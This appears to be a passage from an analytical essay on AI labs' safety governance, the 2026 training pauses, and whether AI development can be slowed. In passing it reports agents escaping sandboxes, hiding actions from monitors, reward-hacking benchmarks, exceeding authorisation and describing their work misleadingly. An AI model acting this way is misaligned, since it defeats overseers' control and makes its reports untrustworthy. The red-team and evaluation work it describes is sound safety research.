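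Anthropic's repairs were fairly simple. It blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and calls a human. A company that had warned for years about AI escaping human control could have closed those connections sooner. According to Nolan, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. It made the incidents public three months later, so bad publicity can't have caused the first transfers.

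### Who can stop a release, and who can object

The institute's evidence allows a comparison of the rules at five companies in mid-2026:

| Company | Power to stop a release | What it publishes about intended behaviour | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Has a senior officer for its safety policy, and outside reviews of its risk reports | System prompts and a full description | 5.7 |
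| Google DeepMind | Unclear whether anyone could stop one without top executives | Neither | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | A safety group advises, but leaders can overrule it | A full description | 5.4 |
| Meta | No stated power for the board | Neither so far | 4.7 |
| xAI | No named decision-maker | Some system prompts | 1.0 |

The whistleblowing score is the average score on 29 questions, such as whether staff can report a problem anonymously and whether the policy covers broken safety promises. A company gets zero on any question for which the institute finds no information, so xAI's 1.0 partly reflects missing information. All five companies got zero for checking whether their reporting systems work and for watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation.

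A good policy also doesn't prevent disputes. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denied, and said that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised. An engineer at Google DeepMind says that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work, but Google disputes his account. The institute found no reported retaliation at Anthropic, which could mean that employees there feel free to speak or that they are too frightened to complain.

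### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, has published four editions of its index. The latest, from summer 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute collected public documents and sent each company a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the areas they knew. Each area's score is the average of its reviewers' grades, and a company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

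| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |
| Overall score (maximum 4.3) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
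| Overall grade | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, while China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The letter grades make some gaps look larger than they are. OpenAI scored 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the index describes that same score as a C+ in one place. xAI was 0.05 short of a D−.

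The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the index's grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The institute admits that it can't verify what companies tell it and often can't distinguish a company with poor safeguards from one that says little about good ones. Its evidence also ends several weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, so the grades for OpenAI and Anthropic don't reflect the summer's failures.

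The institute isn't neutral either. It organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The index's 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed that statement, whether it answered the institute's questionnaire, and whether its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk. Because that acknowledgement counts towards a company's score, it is harder to use the index to find out whether such leaders run safer companies.

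The effect is probably small. All three indicators belong to the information-sharing area, which has ten in all and makes up a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers gave each indicator equal weight, the three would account for

3/10 × 1/6 = 5 per cent

of a company's result. Leaving out the whole area lowers all five scores in the table but doesn't change their order. Nor does the institute seem to favour its friends, since Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 and his company failed.

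Tests of the models themselves produce a different ranking. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a public tracker in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent, and two Anthropic models were at 4.1 per cent. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. A company's ranking can also vary widely from one danger to another, as two other Google models did best at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document or web page.

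Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself and controls the findings. But its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the tests.

### Fatalism and accidents in other industries

Psychologists have studied fatalism among managers for decades, mostly in factories. For example, a fatalistic manager may not bother to repair the guard on a metal press.

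In *Managers' attitudes towards safety and accident prevention*, Rundmo and Hale (2003) questioned 210 presidents, vice-presidents and other managers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian industrial company, in 1997 and 1998. Eight attitudes together explained up to nearly 40 per cent of the variation in the managers' safety behaviour. Low fatalism, high commitment, giving safety priority and awareness of risk seemed to be among the most important.

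The eight attitudes together explained 40 per cent of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63, high for a study of attitudes. If they had contributed equally and independently, fatalism would have explained 5 per cent, a correlation of about 0.22. The managers were also attending a company safety course, where few people would want to admit that they ignore safety.

Bayram, Arpat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 391 managers in the metal industry of Denizli, Turkey, for *From Beliefs to Behavior*, a preprint that no journal had reviewed. They found a link between managers' fatalism and violations of safety rules (p < 0.001). The link is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could still be weak. In a sample of 391, a simple correlation of only 0.17 would pass the same test, and it would explain less than 3 per cent of the variation.

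Bayram and colleagues recommend that companies consider fatalistic beliefs when they recruit managers. A single survey isn't enough to support that, because it can't show whether the fatalism came first. Managers may have become fatalistic after seeing many accidents. Some of the earlier research they cite points to other causes of unsafe behaviour. One study found that support from management had about three times as much effect on workers' preventive behaviour as the workers' own fatalism. Another found that people paid by performance hurried and broke safety rules.

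Henning and colleagues (2008), in *The influence of individual differences on organizational safety attitudes*, found that fatalism was related to safety attitudes even after allowing for other personal traits. Attitudes don't necessarily determine behaviour, however. In *Danger*, a review of research on managers, Flin (2003) concludes that supervisors, site managers and senior managers each have a distinct effect on safety, but that few studies have examined how.

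Together, these studies make it likely that fatalistic managers are somewhat worse at preventing accidents. This is less clear for the heads of AI companies. Turkey's metal industry reported 50,173 accidents and 75 deaths in 2022, so a manager there can see that plants with guards and training have fewer injuries. Fatalism about such accidents is a mistake. But nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to learn from, and a leader who doubts that today's safeguards would stop one may be right.

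The research also covers hundreds of managers, many of whom work close to the machinery, whereas frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen influential leaders. The research is most relevant to the routine parts of AI safety. A test environment with an open internet connection is much like an industrial press without a guard, and a manager who ignores one of these hazards would probably ignore the other.

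### Does belief explain the differences?

Whether more worried leaders run safer companies depends on how one measures worry. In May 2023 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Musk and Zuckerberg did not sign it, and their companies now have lower safety grades than the other three. But two months earlier Musk was the only one of the five leaders to sign the letter asking for a six-month pause, and his company now has the lowest grade of the five.

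Even the better match is weak evidence, because if three of five companies have worried leaders, those three would rank in the top three by chance one time in ten.

A leader's worry about AI may matter less than whether they think restraint would help. Amodei and Musk both take the risk of extinction seriously, but Amodei has a plan for slowing down, while Musk often says that he can't stop the race. If so, Anthropic's much better record than xAI's would fit the research on factory managers. But there are other possible explanations. xAI is the youngest of the five companies and has had less time to build a safety team. It also started far behind, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If the former employees are right that Musk dislikes censorship, that would explain the image scandal better than fatalism does.

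Money partly explains the companies' scores. Testing is expensive, and Mistral, which is much smaller than its American rivals, came last. But Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, got a D+, and Anthropic scored higher than Google DeepMind, whose parent company is far richer. Mistral's result could reflect its leaders' attitudes as well as its limited money, since they play down the dangers of advanced AI.

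Competition affects every company, whatever its leader believes. Trout argues that a company spends too much of its research budget on winning when a race for market share threatens its survival, and that it has less reason to prevent a disaster if it expects the government to rescue it afterward. OpenAI's history suggests how strong such pressures can be. Altman, who signed the statement on extinction, has led the company almost without interruption since 2019. Under him it promised a large safety team, dissolved it, reportedly cut testing to days, and then built the monitoring of 2026. His beliefs may have changed too, but competition is a more obvious cause of the shorter testing, and the break-in is a more obvious cause of the monitoring.

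Laws can also improve companies' practices without changing their leaders' minds. The five companies in the table have all published and updated safety frameworks. Musk and Zuckerberg disagree about the danger, but both their companies have a framework. The institute links the latest updates to approaching deadlines in Europe and America.

A company's weak safeguards could also shape its leader's attitude. A leader whose company has neglected safety may find it comforting to believe that nothing would have helped.

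The best evidence would come from a company that changed its leaders while its money, rivals and legal duties stayed the same. Meta is a rough example. The institute's reviewers noticed that it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after it reshuffled its leadership, and its grade rose from D to D+. But legal deadlines were also approaching in those months, so the reshuffle may not explain the improvement.

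Flin suggests that companies in other industries regularly measure senior managers' commitment to safety, through staff surveys and by having employees appraise their bosses. AI companies could do the same. The Future of Life Institute recommends that they survey staff anonymously and aim for at least 70 per cent to agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. If several companies asked the same questions every year and published the answers, outsiders could see whether a new leader, a new law or a bad accident changed the results.

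## Whether AI development can be slowed, and what it has cost

Between June and early December 2026, frontier developers and the US government held back AI models or training at least nine times. People who say that nobody can slow AI down have to show that these delays either weren't real or were too small to matter.

### The delays of 2026

| Start | Who decided | What stopped | What carried on | How long | Why it ended |
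|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | US government | Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Training | At least seven days | Officials saw "significant progress"; Mythos 5 returned first, for some users |
| June | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Broad release of GPT-5.6 | Training | – | OpenAI turned to a release in stages |
| August | OpenAI | Some training | Other training | Two weeks | OpenAI had added monitoring |
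| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments; some cybersecurity tests | Other training | Several weeks | Anthropic had tightened its network and added automatic blocking |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Sales of released models | 11 days | OpenAI had repaired the flaws it found |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on its successor | 50 days until GPT-6.2 Astra | The successor was ready |
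| 30 September | Google | General access to Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted access | – | – |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | Still in force |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Internal work | – | Still in force |

Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that a government directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to its two models, and that the White House then asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. A week into the suspension, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, put the chance that it would end by 1 July at slightly under 50%. Both interventions, and Google's later restriction on Gemini 4 Argon, kept customers from using existing models but did not stop any company from building new ones.

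OpenAI's September pause stopped training, but it has ended. The company restarted training on 1 October and announced this three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and the internal use of frontier models, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

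OpenAI used those 11 days to have teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments. Some used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. The company repaired the flaws and blocked internet access before it restarted. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes.

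OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The company also told Bloomberg that it was unhappy with how the model described its work to users (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). An agent that exceeds its instructions and describes its work badly is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so Zuckerberg could cite this delay as evidence that the market already rewards caution.

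Anthropic said in its prospectus of 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights (trained parameters) and other intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In an essay five weeks later, Amodei wrote that the delay was also meant to improve alignment. He said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January.

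The essay also describes staff transfers that may matter more than the date. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving Anthropic's models to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Unlike a late start, a transfer of that size could slow capability research for as long as those people stay in their new jobs. But Diario TI notes that Amodei presents all these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

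### What the delays cost

Amodei's first pacing essay appeared on a Saturday, and AI stocks fell when markets opened on Monday. The investor Gene Munster, quoted in Asianet Newsable (2026), counted drops of 4 to 8 per cent in several major AI stocks. The chip company Broadcom lost 4.8 per cent, although its chief executive said the debate hadn't changed his view of long-term demand.

Munster thought investors had overreacted. He compared the proposed slowdown to a car going from 200 miles an hour to 195. At that speed, a year's progress would take about nine days longer. The falls don't cleanly measure what pacing would cost, because traders were also thinking about new regulation, President Trump's hostility to the idea, and the danger Amodei had described. Shares in the security company CrowdStrike rose nearly 14 per cent the same day, probably because investors expected more attacks by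 AI rather than less AI.

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November raised $81 billion, the most in history, even though the prospectus had disclosed the delay. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Eadicicco. On 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay, the shares rose by 15.9 per cent to $106.45, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. That added roughly $180 billion to the company's value.

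The six-week delay surely doesn't explain the $180 billion rise in Anthropic's market value, since investors could have read about the delay in October. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post by a software developer, points out that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy the shares. The price was also recovering from a slide the week before, and The Business Times mentions a report that Anthropic was about to make an announcement about encryption. At most, one can conclude that the delay didn't frighten investors enough to outweigh these other factors.

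Nobody has published a figure for lost revenue. Amodei writes of "costly delays", and the prospectus warns that pauses could postpone revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors. A rough estimate is possible from its third-quarter revenue, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives as $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months. Suppose that revenue would have kept growing at that rate every 13 weeks, and that a six-week delay pushes all later growth back by six weeks. Revenue at any later date would then be lower by

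1 − 1.45^(−6/13) = 16 per cent.

That is a loss of about $2.6 billion on quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion. The actual loss could be much smaller, because Anthropic can still win customers for its existing models, and smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time. It could also be larger if customers leave and don't come back.

Anthropic may have lost more from an earlier delay. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei said that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic afterwards held the largest listing in history, so a company can evidently survive losing part of its lead. Amodei's estimate also flatters his own company, since it implies that Anthropic was months ahead.

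Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, but he attributes this to disappointing models, a problem with how Fable retains customers' data, and an impressive competitor. OpenAI did better even though it had also slowed down, pausing training in August and again in September.

Google is the most likely to have benefited, because it released models while the other two were holding some back. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a site that republishes other people's commentary, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. But OpenAI also says that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Anthropic's best Fable model on multistep professional work. These claims about test scores don't show that customers changed supplier because of a pause.

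Use of Chinese developers' open-source models surged in June on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, according to Axios. The surge coincided with the American government's restrictions, but Axios attributes it to customers who wanted to spend less on AI. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors, who might pay less for AI companies if the government could delay their best products.

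### Why sceptics don't count this as slowing down

In September, several chief executives agreed that AI should slow down, but none named a model they would delay. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complains that they didn't say whether slowing meant an extra week of tests or six months between model generations. Vice President Vance said the companies' requests for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

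Companies kept releasing new models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out shortly before Amodei's first essay, in the same month. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model on 17 November, and a conversational version of the smaller one on 23 November. Spending hasn't slowed either. The Los Angeles Times reports that Meta alone plans to invest up to $145 billion this year.

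Outsiders also can't verify Anthropic's six-week delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Anthropic will also decide when its safeguards are good enough to start. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the later stages of their training. If so, Anthropic gave up little by delaying. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus could lead to legal action against the company.

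Even a genuine delay may achieve very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the model, Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because researchers keep working during the delay, and the training run can then use what they have learned.

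Lifland expects Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may help to build its successors to cause more delay than a single late start, because the wait recurs with each model and the delays add up. If the company applied it to every new model while AI was taking over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, so the comparison between the measures is more useful than the exact dates.

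The delays also look small beside the recent acceleration. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose that a company doubles its speed and then stands completely still for six weeks of the year. It still makes

2 × 46/52 = 1.77

times as much progress as in the year before. At the bottom of METR's range, the figure is 1.15. Anthropic may well have gone more slowly than it could have, but it was probably still going faster than in 2025.

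A company can hold back a release without slowing development. According to Exame's summary of an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, both companies have unreleased models that surpass anything on the market in mathematics, science and AI research and are harder to control. Staff have discussed keeping such models inside the laboratory permanently. That would protect the public from misuse, but it wouldn't slow progress if the company used the models for research. Outsiders would also know less about what was coming.

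Sceptics doubt that the companies can do much more than this. American competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and Amodei himself called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". China hasn't agreed to any limit. Munster cited the prisoner's dilemma when he said, "There's no way these companies are going to measurably back off."

### What a short delay can prove

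Sceptics argue with good reason that companies slowed down very little in 2026, but even one short, real delay refutes the claim that slowing down is impossible. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days during a fierce race. It then shelved a flagship model and had a better one on sale seven weeks later. The company kept its place among the leaders after both decisions.

OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, or 7 per cent of a year. That is more than the 2.5 per cent in Munster's comparison with the car, though the August pause covered only some of the training.

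The weaker claim that nobody will slow down *enough to matter* is much more plausible, and nothing in 2026 refutes it. All the training pauses were short enough that a company could expect to keep its customers, and the summer ones followed embarrassing accidents. A company that has just broken into other people's systems has good reasons to stop for two weeks, whatever it thinks about pacing. Nolan quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who welcomed the August pauses but asked that companies act next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events". Anthropic's November delay comes closer to what Roon asked for, if Amodei is right that no incident caused it.

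The June interventions are better evidence about governments than about companies. Within days, officials got two competing developers to withhold models they wanted to sell. If a government can stop a release, it could presumably also forbid a training run, although it would need to know the run was happening.

### Is slowing feasible if stopping is not?

Amodei wants to slow AI development but says halting it is infeasible, mainly because an authoritarian state might then develop powerful AI first. The same objection may apply to his own plan, since China could also catch up if the United States only slowed down.

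Suppose that America leads by *L* months, that its companies cut their speed to a fraction *f* of today's, and that China carries on as before. China catches up after *L* / (1 − *f*) months. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so take a lead of nine months:

| American speed, compared with today | Months until China catches up | Extra time gained by then |
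|---|---|---|
| 0% (a halt) | 9 | 9 months |
| 50% | 18 | 9 months |
| 80% | 45 | 9 months |

At half speed, American companies would need 18 months to make the progress they now make in nine, so safety researchers would gain nine months. At 80 per cent speed, they would need 45 months to make 36 months' progress, again a gain of nine. A slowdown can last much longer than a halt, but it gives researchers the same amount of extra time before the companies' nine-month lead runs out.

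The two parts of Amodei's position are therefore consistent if he means that an *indefinite* halt is infeasible, but not if he means that any pause is, because a pause of a few months would use up no more of the lead than a longer slowdown with the same total delay. He does have reasons to prefer the slowdown. Researchers would get newer models to study, and he believes they learn far more from capable models than from weak ones. Companies would keep earning, and could speed up again if China came close.

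Slowing down instead of stopping therefore doesn't gain him the extra year or two he wants unless China also slows down or tighter chip controls hold it back. An American halt or slowdown might itself slow Chinese developers, if they learn from American models. If nothing slows China, his plan gains too little time, for the same reason as the halt he rejects.

Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage of time. He thinks making the risk very small will take a slowdown of many years, longer than any American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei's argument about authoritarian states doesn't rule out this plan, because the pause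 would end before China caught up. But if the talks failed, the pause would have used up part of the lead for nothing.

Amodei also says that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". So he must think that one company can stop but that getting everyone to stop is infeasible. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would, his real objection is China; otherwise, he is relying on AI's benefits and on his confidence that people can build it safely, for which Mowshowitz finds no argument in the essay.

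Anthropic's own statements about slowing AI are in tension. In June the company said that the world ought to have the option of slowing or temporarily halting frontier AI, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026). Anthropic may not want to use that option yet, but it would be odd to ask for it while considering it infeasible. The October prospectus is harder to reconcile with Amodei's essays. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors there that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and that it won't pace itself unless the whole industry does. A month later, Amodei called the full version of that process dangerous for any company. Legal caution explains some of the difference, since a prospectus has to warn investors about everything that might go wrong, but both documents describe the same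 company's plans.

### A harder test

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than one-off decisions. A delay that met his standard would also fairly test whether companies can slow down enough to matter.

Several companies, including Google, would have to hold back at once. OpenAI's and Anthropic's August pauses may have overlapped, but nobody had arranged this, and other developers carried on. The companies would need to publish their original training schedules beforehand so that nobody could present an ordinary gap as restraint. Outside evaluators would then check the records of which jobs ran on which computers. From these, they could also tell whether smaller experiments were making up for the lost time and whether a new model was already helping to build its successor.

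The delay would also have to be long enough to put the participating companies at a disadvantage. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a six-month delay would give any rival that stayed out a good chance of overtaking those that took part. Customers might leave, and shareholders would certainly notice. If the companies kept to the delay anyway, sceptics could no longer say that competition makes a serious slowdown impossible. The sceptics would be right about voluntary agreements if one company broke away in the second month, though a law with penalties might still succeed.

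Anthropic could run a small part of this test in January, since it already has outside evaluators in its offices. They could confirm when pretraining starts and whether the safeguards the company was waiting for are in place.
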